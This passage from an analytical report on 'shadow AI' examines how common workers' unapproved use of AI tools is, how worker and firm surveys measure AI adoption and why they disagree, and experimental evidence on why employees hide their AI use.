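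Under this misreading, an employee who uses the company's licensed assistant once a week counts as a case of shadow AI. A successful rollout would also look like a security failure, because giving everyone an approved tool would raise the 45%.

### From accounts to people

Multiplying the two shares gives a better estimate. If the 67% is a share of the 45% who regularly use AI, then about 30% of employees (0.45 × 0.67) regularly use it through a non-corporate account on a company device. TechRadar's *Forget stolen passwords* (2026) interprets the 67% this way. The previous year's report gives some support for this interpretation, since its 72% was a share of routine AI users, according to DomainTools (2025).

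But Verizon's 2026 wording is just "users". If that includes people who open a chatbot once a quarter, the share among regular users might be lower, since someone who relies on AI every day has more reason to ask for a company account.

The same calculation for the previous year gives 0.15 × 0.72, or about 11% of employees. On this assumption, regular use through personal accounts nearly tripled in a year, even though the share of users with such accounts fell. Regular use by people without such accounts grew faster, from about 4% to 15% of employees. Employers therefore had control over a larger share of use, but the amount outside their control also grew. Some of this growth may come from changes in who contributes data to Verizon.

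The 30% doesn't measure how many people broke a rule, and it's hard to say whether the true figure is higher or lower. TechRadar calls the personal accounts unauthorised, and Verizon uses the term "shadow AI" for them, but an employer may allow personal accounts for public material or have no rule about them. Someone who uses only a company account can also breach policy with what she uploads, as may have happened at CISA with an officially permitted tool. Verizon also found that at the average company more than 15% of users had unauthorised AI extensions in their browsers, and these can read the pages a person visits whatever account she uses for her chatbot.

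The figures from 1Password (27%), the Melbourne survey after the change of base (32%) and Verizon's logs (30%) are close, but this is partly luck, since they measure tools, breaches and accounts respectively. Still, a quarter to a third of workers seems a reasonable estimate for 2025, at least among people who work at computers. The share is probably higher now if regular use has kept growing at anything like the rate Verizon saw. The surveys that report 59% or 80% rely on a broader meaning of "unapproved", which may be legitimate, since a tool that nobody has assessed is also unapproved.

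### When workers give the wrong answer

Two of those three figures depend on what people said about themselves, and some will have denied a breach for fear of losing their jobs. The Melbourne survey was anonymous, but Gillespie and colleagues think it may still understate misuse because of social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression.

Workers can also report unapproved use that never happened. A respondent may assume that her tool is unapproved because no one mentioned it to her, when the IT department has in fact cleared it. She may count her browser's spell checker as unapproved AI, or tick boxes at random to finish the survey and get paid. At a company that praises early adopters, she may also boast of using a new tool without permission when she hasn't.

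Whether these errors cancel out depends on how common unapproved use is. Suppose that a fifth of those who use unapproved AI deny it, and a tenth of those who don't use it say that they do. If the true share is 30%, the survey result would be 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.1, or 31%, which is close to the true figure. The same errors would give 17% if the true share were 10%, and 52% if it were 60%. So a survey can overstate a rare behaviour and understate a common one, and nobody can tell from the answers alone which has happened.

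Surveys can get round the problem by asking about other people, because describing a colleague's behaviour carries less risk. In the Melbourne survey, 47% of AI users said they had used AI at work in ways that could be considered inappropriate, and 63% had seen or heard of others doing so. The 16-point difference is not a reliable measure of how many people lied about themselves.

The share of workers who know of a colleague misusing AI can be much higher than the share who misuse it, because many people can notice the same offender. If only 10% of workers misuse AI and everyone knows the habits of ten colleagues, the chance of knowing at least one offender is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Admitted misuse was far above 10%, so people must know much less about their colleagues than this example assumes. But the share who know of an offender depends as much on how visible misuse is as on how common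 it is. The same goes for UpGuard's finding that 70% of employees were aware of sensitive data being shared with AI tools. Asking each person how many of their five closest colleagues misuse AI would be more useful, although the answers would still mix observation with gossip.

A list experiment protects respondents better. The researcher randomly splits the sample into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I have taken a work call on holiday" or "I have worked from a café". The other group sees the same four and a fifth: "I have used an AI tool that my employer has not approved." Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them. If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.2, the difference of 0.3 implies that 30% have used unapproved AI. An individual's count reveals whether they have done so only if they are in the second group and report five, which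 means they have, or zero, which means they have not.

The surveys in the table asked workers directly about unapproved use. If they had also included a list experiment, the two results could be compared. A direct answer of 30% and a list estimate of 42%, for example, would suggest that 12% of workers conceal their use even in an anonymous questionnaire. A list estimate below the direct answer would suggest that some workers exaggerated their use or answered carelessly.

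This protection makes the result much less precise. If 30% of 1,000 people say yes to a direct question, the margin of error is about three percentage points. A list experiment with 500 people in each group has a margin of roughly 12 points if people's counts typically differ from the average by about one statement. Reducing that to three points would take about 19,000 people. The Melbourne team had more than that across all its countries, but with 1,003 people, Cybernews could not have reliably distinguished a quarter from a third. The method also assumes that the fifth statement doesn't change how people answer the other four, and it protects people less if the harmless statements are true of nearly everyone.

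Even a perfect list experiment would only remove respondents' reason to lie. It wouldn't correct the answers of workers who don't know whether their employer has approved a tool, which may be the bigger problem. In the Melbourne survey, 56% of AI users had at some point used AI at work without knowing whether it was allowed. A survey could avoid this problem by asking which tools people used, through which account and for what kind of data, and having researchers compare the answers with each employer's rules. The researchers would need employers' cooperation, which is harder to get than a panel of anonymous respondents.

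## Whether hidden use distorts estimates of AI adoption

By 2025, surveys of American workers had found that 35% to 40% used AI at work, while the main survey of American firms found that only 5% to 7% of firms did. Shadow AI could explain the gap if staff were using chatbots without their employers noticing. Statistics based on employers' answers would then be badly wrong. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) considers this explanation but attributes most of the gap to the wording of the question in the firm survey.

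### What the Census Bureau asked

The firm figure comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the US Census Bureau sends to about 1.2 million businesses in rotation, with new results every two weeks. From September 2023 the Bureau asked whether the business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The question was about production and not simple tasks like drafting emails, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), so a plumbing firm whose office manager writes adverts with ChatGPT could truthfully answer no.

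In November 2025 the Bureau changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", and the measured rate rose from about 10% to 17%. Actual use can't have grown that much in a few weeks, so the old wording had missed use that the firms themselves knew about.

A European survey suggests that the reworded question still misses much of firms' AI use. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, coordinates a survey of firms with at least 10 employees, which the person in charge of IT is supposed to answer. It lists eight kinds of AI technology and asks whether the firm uses any of them. In 2025, 20% of EU firms used at least one, but only 4% used AI in production. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) used the relationship between these two rates across European countries to predict the American one. From the 7% of US firms that used AI in production in early 2025, they projected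 that 34% used it for some purpose. The 10% recorded in October 2025 would imply 45.4%, whereas the reworded question found 17%.

So at least half of the predicted rate is missing. Leaving out firms with fewer than 10 employees makes little difference. The European survey's list of technologies probably matters more, since a manager who wouldn't think of speech recognition as AI may tick it when it is listed. The European survey also asks about current use, not just the last two weeks, and the Census Bureau doesn't specify who in the firm should answer.

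The 45.4% prediction may also be too high. No European country had more than about 9% of firms using AI in production, so the prediction extrapolates beyond the data. The method also assumes that American firms interpreted "producing goods or services" as narrowly as European firms interpreted the question about production. If some American firms were already including AI used in marketing, the prediction counts that use twice.

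Even if the prediction is right, the shortfall doesn't measure hidden use, because the European figures also come from managers, who can't report what they don't know. Hidden use could explain the shortfall only if the Americans who answered knew less about their firms than European IT managers did. Some evidently knew little, since 10% to 11% answered "do not know" in late 2025. If all of those firms used AI, the American rate would rise to about 29%, still below 34%. But this calculation leaves out anyone who wrongly answered "no".

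The official rate has since risen, reaching 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the Bureau's figures. Since 19 October, following an executive order, the questionnaire has used the term "Super Intelligence", with a note that this was formerly called AI. The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many people. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), Willison, a software developer, averaged the last six surveys under the old name and found rates of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.3% for those with one to four.

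Part of this growth may come from employers officially adopting tools their staff already used. If a firm discovers that forty employees have ChatGPT accounts and buys them licences, its survey answer changes from no to yes although use has hardly changed. In that case, hidden use made the measured adoption rate too low in 2025 and is making growth look too fast in 2026.

### Counting firms and counting people

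Wording is only one reason estimates differ. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, an April note from the Federal Reserve, compared the Census Bureau's figure with two others from late 2025. One came from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of working-age adults that Bick and two of his co-authors run. The other came from the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which goes to senior executives.

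| Survey | Who answers | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Someone at the firm | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | Workers employed at firms that use AI | 78% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | Workers employed at firms that use large language models | 54% |

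The last two rows are employment-weighted rates, which count each firm in proportion to its number of employees. Weighting can change a rate a great deal, because the 95% of American firms with fewer than 50 employees employ only 27% of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees make up under 1% of firms but employ 56% of workers.

A hypothetical economy shows how far apart the three kinds of figure can be even when everyone answers correctly. It has 95 firms with 10 employees each and five firms with 410 each, for a total of 3,000 workers. Fourteen of the small firms and four of the large ones adopt AI, so the firm rate is 18%. These 18 firms employ 140 + 1,640 = 1,780 people, so the employment-weighted rate is 59%. If half the staff at adopting firms and a tenth of the staff at other firms use AI, there are 890 + 122 = 1,012 users, or 34% of workers. Only 12% of users work at firms that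 haven't adopted AI.

The 34% and the 18% have different denominators, so subtracting one from the other does not show that about half of all AI use was unknown to employers.

Errors also affect the two firm rates differently. If the manager answering for one of the four large adopters doesn't know that the firm uses AI and says no, the firm rate falls only from 18% to 17%, but the employment-weighted rate falls from 59% to 46%.

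Allen considers the choice of unit, and the samples that go with it, the most important source of the differences. That seems right for the gap between the Census Bureau's figure and the worker survey, but weighting accounts for less than a quarter of the gap between the two firm surveys. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, weighted the Bureau's data for November 2025 to January 2026 by employment. This raised the rate from 18% to 32%, closing 14 points of the 60-point gap with the executive survey's 78%. According to *Mind the Gap*, removing the weights from the executive survey lowers its figure only to 69%.

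Other features of the executive survey probably push its figure up. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) combines it with similar surveys in Britain, Germany and Australia. Executives first answered questions about their own use of AI, which may have made them more likely to say yes, and then chose from a list of technologies, as in the Eurostat survey. Allen adds that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report AI as an efficiency measure, whereas they might have been reluctant to admit to it soon after ChatGPT appeared.

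Yotzov and colleagues suggest a different reason, that executives know more about their firms than whoever fills in the Census Bureau's form. That can't fully explain the gap, because in Germany the executives' figure was 65% and Eurostat's was 26%, even though Eurostat's respondents are IT managers, who ought to know what technology their firm uses. The Census Bureau's data also have a weakness, since only about 10% of the businesses it contacted for the working paper's survey replied. That was still about 117,000 businesses, but nobody knows whether the other 90% use AI at the same rate.

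### Whether executives' answers rule out shadow AI

Surveys from 2023 and 2024 found that a fair amount of workers' AI use happened without their managers' knowledge or approval, which could have made workers' answers differ from firms'. But executives now say that 78% of the labour force works at firms with AI, which leaves little room for firms where staff use AI without the leadership knowing. Allen therefore thinks shadow AI is unlikely to still be a major cause of the differences between surveys, though it may still be a real problem for organisations.

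This argument is convincing for the gap between the two firm surveys. Managers supplied both figures, so the difference between 18% and 78% has more to do with which managers answered and what they were asked than with what their staff concealed.

The comparison with workers is harder to settle. The 78% covers AI of every kind, so a bank may count because of its fraud detection software, even if the executive does not know that the marketing team uses chatbots. The worker survey covers only generative AI, so its closest match is the executives' 54% for large language models. Allen notes that 41% and 54% are not far apart. However, if all the workers in the 41% were at firms with language models, 76% of the staff at those firms would have to be using generative AI.

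*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that only one in six detailed occupations had an adoption rate above 70%, and that in most occupations fewer than half of workers used generative AI. These figures are for occupations rather than firms, and a firm with a company-wide licence may well reach 76%. But 76% seems too high for an average, so some of the users probably work at firms whose executives didn't report any use of language models.

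The number depends on which firm survey one believes. The calculation below assumes that half the staff at adopting firms use generative AI, as in the invented economy.

| Firm figure | Workers at adopting firms | Users among them, as a share of all workers | Share of all users who work elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives, any AI | 78% | 39% | 5% |
| Executives, language models | 54% | 27% | 34% |
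| Census Bureau, employment-weighted | 32% | 16% | 61% |

The Census Bureau's figure supports the conclusion without the assumption about half the staff. Even if everyone at the adopting firms used generative AI, they would make up only 32% of workers, so at least nine of the 41 percentage points would have to come from elsewhere. Some of those nine may be government employees, whom a survey of businesses doesn't cover.

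These workers' use isn't necessarily hidden. The Census Bureau also asked firms whether their workers used AI in work tasks. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 23% of firms said yes, while 18% used AI in a business function. Weighted by employment, the figures were 41% and 32%. So at some firms, whoever filled in the form knew that staff used AI, perhaps to tidy up an email with ChatGPT, but didn't count it as use by the business. The reference period could also explain part of the difference, because the main question covers only two weeks and the extra questions on business functions covered six months.

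A more basic limit of Allen's inference is that an executive who says the firm uses AI may know about the customer service bot but not about the legal department's personal Claude accounts. In the invented economy, suppose the 18 adopters have given licences to 300 employees and know of no other use. The other 590 users at these firms are then hidden, as are the 122 at the non-adopters if their managers don't know about them either. Together they make up 70% of all users, but the three adoption rates are still 18%, 34% and 59%, the same as if every user had a licence.

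Hidden use could therefore be widespread even when firms report high adoption rates or when firm and worker surveys closely agree. Allen's inference shows that shadow AI probably doesn't explain why the surveys disagree. Measuring how much shadow AI there is requires asking workers where their tools came from.

### Employer-led and employee-led use in Germany

*Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) draws on about 9,400 interviews with employees, conducted between July and December 2024 without their employers' involvement. The results were weighted to represent German employees covered by social insurance. They show that 64% used AI at work at least occasionally, and 20% used it often or always. Surveys of German firms typically put adoption at 10% to 27%.

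The interviewers also asked each user to name their most important AI application and say whether their employer had introduced it. About a third said yes. As a share of all employees, roughly 21% had a main application that their employer introduced, and 43% had one that their employer didn't introduce.

Among employees whose main AI tool came from their employer, 45% used AI often or always, compared with 23% of those who had found their own. Frequent users in each group made up about 10% of all employees (0.21 × 0.45 and 0.43 × 0.23). So people who had found their own main tool were two thirds of all users but only about half of frequent users.

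Users without an employer-provided tool also used simpler AI. Over 80% of users in both groups used AI for text, but about half of those with an employer's tool used AI that produces diagnoses or analyses, compared with about 30% of those without one. Arntz and colleagues found similar gaps for robots and, to a lesser extent, for image and speech software. Employees can open a chatbot account without their employer's help, but they can't install a robot that way.

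As with free tools, a tool the employer didn't introduce isn't necessarily forbidden, and Arntz and colleagues say only that such use may "potentially" happen without the employer's knowledge. The question also covered only each worker's main tool, so someone who mainly uses her own ChatGPT account may also use the company's translation software. ZEW's *Employees Use AI*, a press release from one of the research institutes involved, says that employers had not introduced most AI applications in use. The survey can't show that, because it didn't ask who had introduced workers' other tools.

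The 64% is also partly due to the survey's broad definition of AI, which covered any program or machine that does tasks that normally need human intelligence. Its examples included the translator DeepL, the voice assistant Siri and industrial robots. When Bick and colleagues asked workers in seven countries in early 2026 whether they used generative AI for their job, no European country exceeded Britain's 36%, and Germany was among the three lowest. The German figure was therefore more than 27 points lower in the later survey than in the earlier one. Hidden use can't explain this gap, because workers answered both surveys.

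The two groups of researchers also seem to disagree about how much employers matter. Arntz and colleagues conclude that AI spread in Germany mainly through individual initiative, because education predicted use much better than workplace characteristics did. *Mind the Gap* finds that workers were much more likely to use AI if their firm encouraged it or provided tools, and that accounting for encouragement nearly eliminated the gap between the US and Europe.

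The two findings can both be right. Arntz and colleagues looked at workplace characteristics such as size, sector and the make-up of the workforce in 2019, which don't determine whether a firm encourages AI. Their interviews are also more than a year older, from a time when fewer employers had AI tools to offer. If encouragement now matters as much as *Mind the Gap* suggests, the employee-led share has probably fallen since 2024. But encouragement may also make workers more willing to report their AI use in a survey. If so, part of the correlation reflects hidden use at firms that discourage AI.

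### Use, intensity and capability

"AI adoption" can mean at least three things, which hidden use affects differently: how many people use AI, how much they use it, and how capable the AI is.

Worker surveys measure the first fairly well, but the research group EIG (2026) points out that they miss AI embedded in specialised software when users don't notice it. Bick and colleagues treat their own figures as a lower bound for this reason. In firm surveys, hidden use lowers the measured adoption rate only if the firm has no other AI use, or if the manager doesn't think the use they know about counts.

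The number of users is a poor guide to how much they use AI. Bick and colleagues report in *Mind the Gap* that 43% of American workers used generative AI for their job in early 2026, but that they used it in only 5.2% of all workers' hours. If users work about as many hours as everyone else, they used it for an average of 12% of their working time, or nearly five hours in a 40-hour week. In Allen's figures from November 2025, only 12% of workers had used it every day in the last week. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of one and a half hours a week.

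If hidden users elsewhere resemble the German employees who found their own tools, they use AI less often than other users. Missing them would then distort estimates of the number of users more than estimates of the amount of use, so it would matter less for estimating AI's effect on productivity than for counting users. But the German figures are averages from 2024, and a few hidden users who rely on AI all day could account for more use than hundreds who open a chatbot once a month.

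Reported hours are also becoming a worse measure of AI use. Someone who spends ten minutes giving instructions to an agent may report ten minutes, even if the agent then works for eight hours, perhaps on the company's files. A survey could ask how long tasks ran or what the agent had access to, though many users wouldn't know.

The third quantity is capability diffusion, or how widely AI of a given level of ability is used. One accountant may correct her spelling with a free chatbot while another uses an agent running one of the most capable models to rebuild the firm's accounts. Both would answer yes to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The survey behind the 41% includes a question about which products people use, but one product can offer several models of very different ability, and many people don't know which one they are using. The Census Bureau's main question doesn't distinguish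 between a voice recognition system and an agent.

Hidden use can distort this quantity even when the other two are almost right. Imagine a company with 1,000 employees, 400 of whom use an approved assistant that runs on an older model. Fifty of the 400 also pay for personal accounts with a leading provider and use its best model for work. The company correctly reports that 40% of its staff use AI. If asked what share use the most capable models for work, it will say none, when the answer is 5%.

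The error can also go the other way. Free accounts often give limited access to the best models, so staff who avoid the company's well-equipped assistant may be using something weaker. The German survey suggests this was the more common pattern in 2024, at least in that employee-led use was mostly simple text work. For severe risk, though, the average matters less than the few people with the most capable tools, and adoption surveys are particularly likely to miss them. A survey of 5,000 workers would include, on average, only five people from a group that makes up 0.1% of the workforce.

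### What providers' own data add

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have published studies of how people use their models, based on samples of conversations. These studies have an advantage for measuring hidden use because they don't depend on workers being honest or managers knowing about it. The provider also knows which model answered, so it has the best information about capability.

The published studies are much less useful for working out who is doing what at work. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick and colleagues compared task figures from Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot with figures from their own survey. The survey showed workers the ten most important tasks for their occupation and asked which they did with generative AI. The four sets of figures differed greatly, and no two had a correlation above 0.4.

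Much of the disagreement seems to come from how the providers' studies sorted conversations into tasks. The researchers usually had the text but not the user's occupation. If a lawyer pastes in a clause and asks for clearer wording, the classifier labels the task as editing a document, although the lawyer would call it drafting a contract. More than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing written materials or documents, but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which the standard American database lists that task. The ten most common tasks made up between 46% and 61% of use in the providers' data, compared with 22% in the survey.

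Economists have used such classifications to estimate which occupations are most exposed to AI, but Bick and colleagues think these estimates are probably inaccurate. They consider the logs better suited to questions about basic activities. The logs and the survey agree on these, since writing ranked first in both OpenAI's data and earlier rounds of the survey. The survey also has a limitation, because it doesn't record uses of AI outside the ten tasks it lists, and unapproved use may often be of this kind.

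The lack of occupation data is a serious limitation for measuring hidden use. If a provider can't tell that a conversation belongs to a nurse, it can't estimate how much AI use in hospitals is unknown to hospital managers. Logs also contain nothing about people who don't use AI, so calculating an adoption rate from them requires outside figures for the number of workers. And because logs count accounts rather than people, an employee with a company account and a personal one is counted twice, and a third time if she also uses another provider. If she runs an open-weight model on her own laptop, that use isn't counted at all.

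Payment records can reveal some hidden use, such as a subscription that an employee charged to a company card and never mentioned. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites data from the payments company Ramp, in which 55.9% of American businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. That is more than twice the Census Bureau's rate for the same month, though Ramp's customers are not a random sample of businesses. Payment records also omit free accounts and those that employees pay for themselves, which employers are most likely to miss.

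Providers could help answer this by publishing, for each model, how much work-related use comes through personal accounts and how much through employer-administered accounts. If people used the most capable models for work mainly through company accounts, hidden use would distort estimates of capability diffusion less than the example of the 50 subscribers suggests. The figures would still not show which personal accounts employers had permitted.

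## Why workers hide their use, and what bans and approved tools change

A worker who uses a free chatbot saves time right away and pays nothing. Her employer has to pay for an approved tool, often from a budget set years earlier. One Australian manager interviewed by Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues worked in four-year regulatory cycles and could miss an investment if nobody had foreseen it early enough. Another said that an approved tool "is going to cost money and that's the issue here". Some employers tolerate personal accounts in the meantime, and one expected to "get rid of people's subscriptions" once Microsoft's Copilot arrived.

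The risks also fall unevenly. A junior consultant who pastes client figures into ChatGPT saves time, but her manager and the firm have to answer for a leak or an invented fact. Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues (2025), in *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies*, questioned 92 mid-level managers at a large consulting firm. On average, they rated ChatGPT's usefulness for drafting pitches at about 5.1 out of seven, its risk at about 4.6 out of five, and their willingness to let analysts use it at only 2.5 out of five.

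These differences explain why permission comes late, but they don't explain why a worker would hide a tool that her employer might well approve. Her decision to hide it depends on what she expects to happen if she tells her employer.

### What a worker gains and loses by telling

Suppose the planner at the water company has been summarising documents with her own account and wonders whether to tell her manager. If she does, she might get a paid licence, some training or help from colleagues. But her manager might also think less of her, fill the hours she saves with more work, or conclude that a chatbot could do her job. Axios' *Secret chatbot use causes workplace rifts* reports that some workers also hide their use to keep an edge over their coworkers.

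A worker gets value *b* from using AI. Disclosing her use would bring her support worth *s*, and being known as an AI user would do her harm *c*. If she hides her use, someone finds out with probability *q*, and she then faces an extra penalty *d* for having hidden it.

| Choice | Value to the worker |
|---|---|
| Don't use AI | 0 |
| Use it and tell | b + s − c |
| Use it and hide it | b − q(c + d) |

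Telling is better than hiding if s + qd is greater than (1 − q)c. With invented values of b = 8, s = 4, c = 10 and d = 20, telling is worth 2 and hiding is worth 8 − 30q, so she tells only if the chance of discovery, q, is above 20%. If her employer offers no support (s = 0), telling is worth −2, so she never tells. She hides her use if the chance of discovery is below about 27% and stops using AI if it is higher. An employer that offers no support can therefore reduce AI use by monitoring more closely, but can't get workers to disclose it that way.

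Some workers stay silent about their AI use without deliberately hiding it. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelancers, found that 39% told clients about their AI use only when asked, and 7% avoided disclosing it altogether. Many considered AI so common that raising the subject felt unnecessary or awkward. Their clients rarely gave written rules and mostly conveyed "a general vibe" about whether they liked AI.

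### How colleagues judge AI users

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants in total. Dolan (2025) describes them in detail in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In the first, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either generative AI or an ordinary dashboard tool. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to think them lazier, more replaceable, less competent and less diligent. They also said they would be less likely to tell anyone about using it.

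The second experiment showed that these fears were realistic. Its 1,215 participants read short descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, from a colleague or from no one. Participants rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than both other groups, so the penalty wasn't just for needing help.

In the third experiment, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did. Their pay depended on how well the chosen candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who never used it, while managers who used it often were more likely to choose daily users. The last experiment, with 1,006 participants, compared manual jobs, such as handwriting notes, with digital ones, such as sending personalised emails. The penalty disappeared for the digital jobs,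 and AI users seemed slightly better suited to them.

The penalty was still large in spring 2026, though it should fade as AI spreads if it shrinks when the evaluator uses AI. Atlassian, which sells workplace software, asked 961 American knowledge workers to judge the same email from an imaginary colleague, with or without a note that AI had helped. Participants who saw the note were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project. They were somewhat more willing to do so when the note said that AI had helped the team and the client (51%) than when it said that AI "saved me time" (43%). Both figures were well below the result for colleagues who didn't mention AI.

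The laziness penalty almost vanished among participants who said their team celebrated AI. Atlassian concludes that changing the culture is the solution. But it didn't assign people to teams, and people who admire AI users may be more likely to join such teams or to describe their team that way.

It isn't clear whether some groups have more reason than others to hide their AI use. In an experiment described in *Research: The hidden penalty of using AI at work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), reviewers who believed an engineer had used AI's help rated the engineer's competence 9% lower for identical code. The penalty was larger for women and older workers. Reif and colleagues found no such differences when they varied the age, gender and occupation of the employees they described.

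The penalty may also extend beyond opinions to behaviour. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* reports that people give less help to a colleague who works with AI, because they come to see that colleague as dependent on it. A worker might hope to gain colleagues' help by disclosing their AI use, so this effect would reduce *s* as well as increase *c*.

Colleagues' judgement can also favour AI use. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) reports that one lecturer, whose colleagues "are in love with AI", preferred not to tell them when an attempt to use it had gone wrong. In a workplace like that, people may share their successes with AI and hide the failures that wasted their time.

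### Credit for effort, and the chance of discovery

Yang and colleagues also tested how managers judge the work itself. They hired two master's students with consulting experience to write four research briefs without AI and then revise them with ChatGPT. Each manager rated both versions of one or two briefs. The researchers told 43 managers which version was which and did not tell the other 49.

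The managers who had to guess rated the AI-assisted versions 0.39 points higher on a seven-point scale and estimated that both versions had taken about the same number of hours. Those who knew estimated that the AI-assisted versions had taken roughly a quarter fewer hours than the originals. The AI-assisted versions had actually taken longer, because the students had written the originals first. An analyst whose pay or promotion depends on visible effort would therefore have done best by using ChatGPT and not telling the manager.

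She would have run little risk of discovery from the text alone. Among managers who had to guess, 78% thought AI had contributed to the versions it had helped write, but 73% thought the same of the versions written without it, a difference that could easily be chance. In another experiment, described by the University of Michigan, people who received everyday messages assumed a human had written them and thought well of the sender. The managers may have been more suspicious because they were attending a course on generative AI. Neither group showed much ability to detect AI use, so a worker's chance of discovery probably depends more on logs than on what readers notice.

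General suspicion also weakens the reward for honesty, because an analyst who avoids ChatGPT can't count on getting credit for it. When Yang and colleagues truthfully told managers that a brief involved no AI, 44% still believed that it did.

Whether people hide their AI use seems to depend more on the task than on the person. *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024) found that people were more inclined to conceal AI use in work tasks, creative writing and messages to other people than when searching for general information. The main reason for concealment was that they expected others to judge them. Personality and demographic background made no significant difference.

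### Workers who fear training their replacement

Stigma may fade as AI becomes ordinary, but fear of replacement could grow as models improve. In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) randomly assigned 1,039 American workers to watch one of two videos about what AI can do at work. Only one video explained that employers can train AI on records of their employees' work. Among participants who had useful work information in private messages or in the prompt history of a personal AI account, those who saw the explanation were about 6% less willing to share any of it with their employer.

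*The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports a later version of the study in which 971 people were offered a $10 bonus for the use of their past survey answers. Of those told that the answers could train AI, 41% refused, compared with 25% of those who weren't told. This is stronger evidence than a stated intention because money was at stake, though it concerns survey answers rather than, say, an experienced engineer's know-how.

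Cullen and colleagues use a model of wage bargaining to explain why it can be rational for workers to hide how they work. In a simple example, a worker produces 100 a year and splits equally with her employer whatever the employer would lose without her. If her job would otherwise go undone, she earns 50. If an AI system trained on her records could produce 60, she adds 40 and earns 20. Hiding how she works is therefore worth up to 30 to her next year, even if it makes her somewhat less productive now.

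The paper concerns work records in general, but prompts record in detail how someone approaches a problem. A worker with rare expertise may therefore keep using her personal account even after her employer offers a free licence, because the employer can read the logs of the company account. Her personal account keeps the prompts from her employer, but the provider of a consumer service may train on them.

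In the model, an employer can sometimes gain by committing not to train AI on its employees' data, because employees then stop holding back. Without that commitment, employees may see an approved tool as another form of surveillance.

### What happens when workers can't keep their use private

Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to sort images for half an hour. For each image, they gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. An HR specialist then rated them, and 30% would be invited back at double the pay. The workers knew that the specialist had been told to judge how accurate each of them would be in another session of the same task.

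Workers who expected the specialist to see only their accuracy switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases, compared with 26.2% for workers who expected the specialist to see how often they switched as well. The second group was also less accurate, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. They gave up some of the accuracy that their next job depended on to look less reliant on AI. Telling workers that the specialist knew about their good record on the platform didn't help.

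Their fear was justified. Almog rehired some of the workers to rate others, and these raters penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

Almog's workers used AI less because they couldn't hide what they did. *Shadow AI thrives under punitive social evaluation* studied people who could hide their use, and many of them did. In its three studies, one of them preregistered, 1,678 people completed a small job application for real rewards, and 477 others served as evaluators. When applicants had to disclose their use of AI, visible use fell substantially, but some used it secretly. HR professionals who didn't know about the AI rated the secret users' applications highest. As knowledge of the penalty for disclosing AI use spread, secret use nearly doubled.

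The high ratings don't prove that secrecy or AI made the applications better. Applicants chose whether to use AI covertly, and those who did may have been more skilled or more practised with it. The evaluators also couldn't mark an application down for AI they didn't know about. Whatever the reason for the ratings, an employer who rewards the highest-rated applications would be rewarding people who broke the disclosure rule.

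### From a job application to an office

An applicant who admits to using AI gets no licence, training or help in return, so the planner's choice *s* is zero. An applicant who hides it risks losing a small payment, whereas an employee could lose a job she has held for years. For both reasons, a disclosure rule would probably lead a smaller share of employees than of applicants to hide their use. But employees have months to learn what goes unnoticed, and a colleague's low opinion lasts longer than a stranger's.

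Reif told Dolan that the penalty might be weaker when evaluators already know the person, since her participants were giving first impressions of strangers. A manager who has watched someone work hard for ten years has better evidence of their diligence than a note saying they used ChatGPT.

Experiments also assign disclosure at random, while employees choose whom to tell. In a separate Atlassian survey of 1,006 knowledge workers, nearly 80% said they were open about their AI use with managers and peers. The penalty for disclosure could still be large if people mostly tell those who won't mind. In that case, the experiments overstate the penalty for people who choose to disclose. The workers who stay silent may be the ones who would be penalized most, and a rule requiring everyone to disclose would affect them in particular.

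Almog's study comes closest to ordinary work, because real freelancers did a kind of job they often do, with further paid work at stake. The managers in the consulting experiment judged documents like those they handle every week, though the students used ChatGPT 3.5, which is now very old. Both studies found that workers were worse off in some way when their AI use was visible. The effect probably runs in the same direction in offices, but the near doubling of secret use is much less likely to occur there.

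These effects may not last, either. *Inspired or entitled?* suggests that as AI use becomes standard, observers infer less about people from whether they use it and respond more to the work they produce with it.

### Four responses and what they should do

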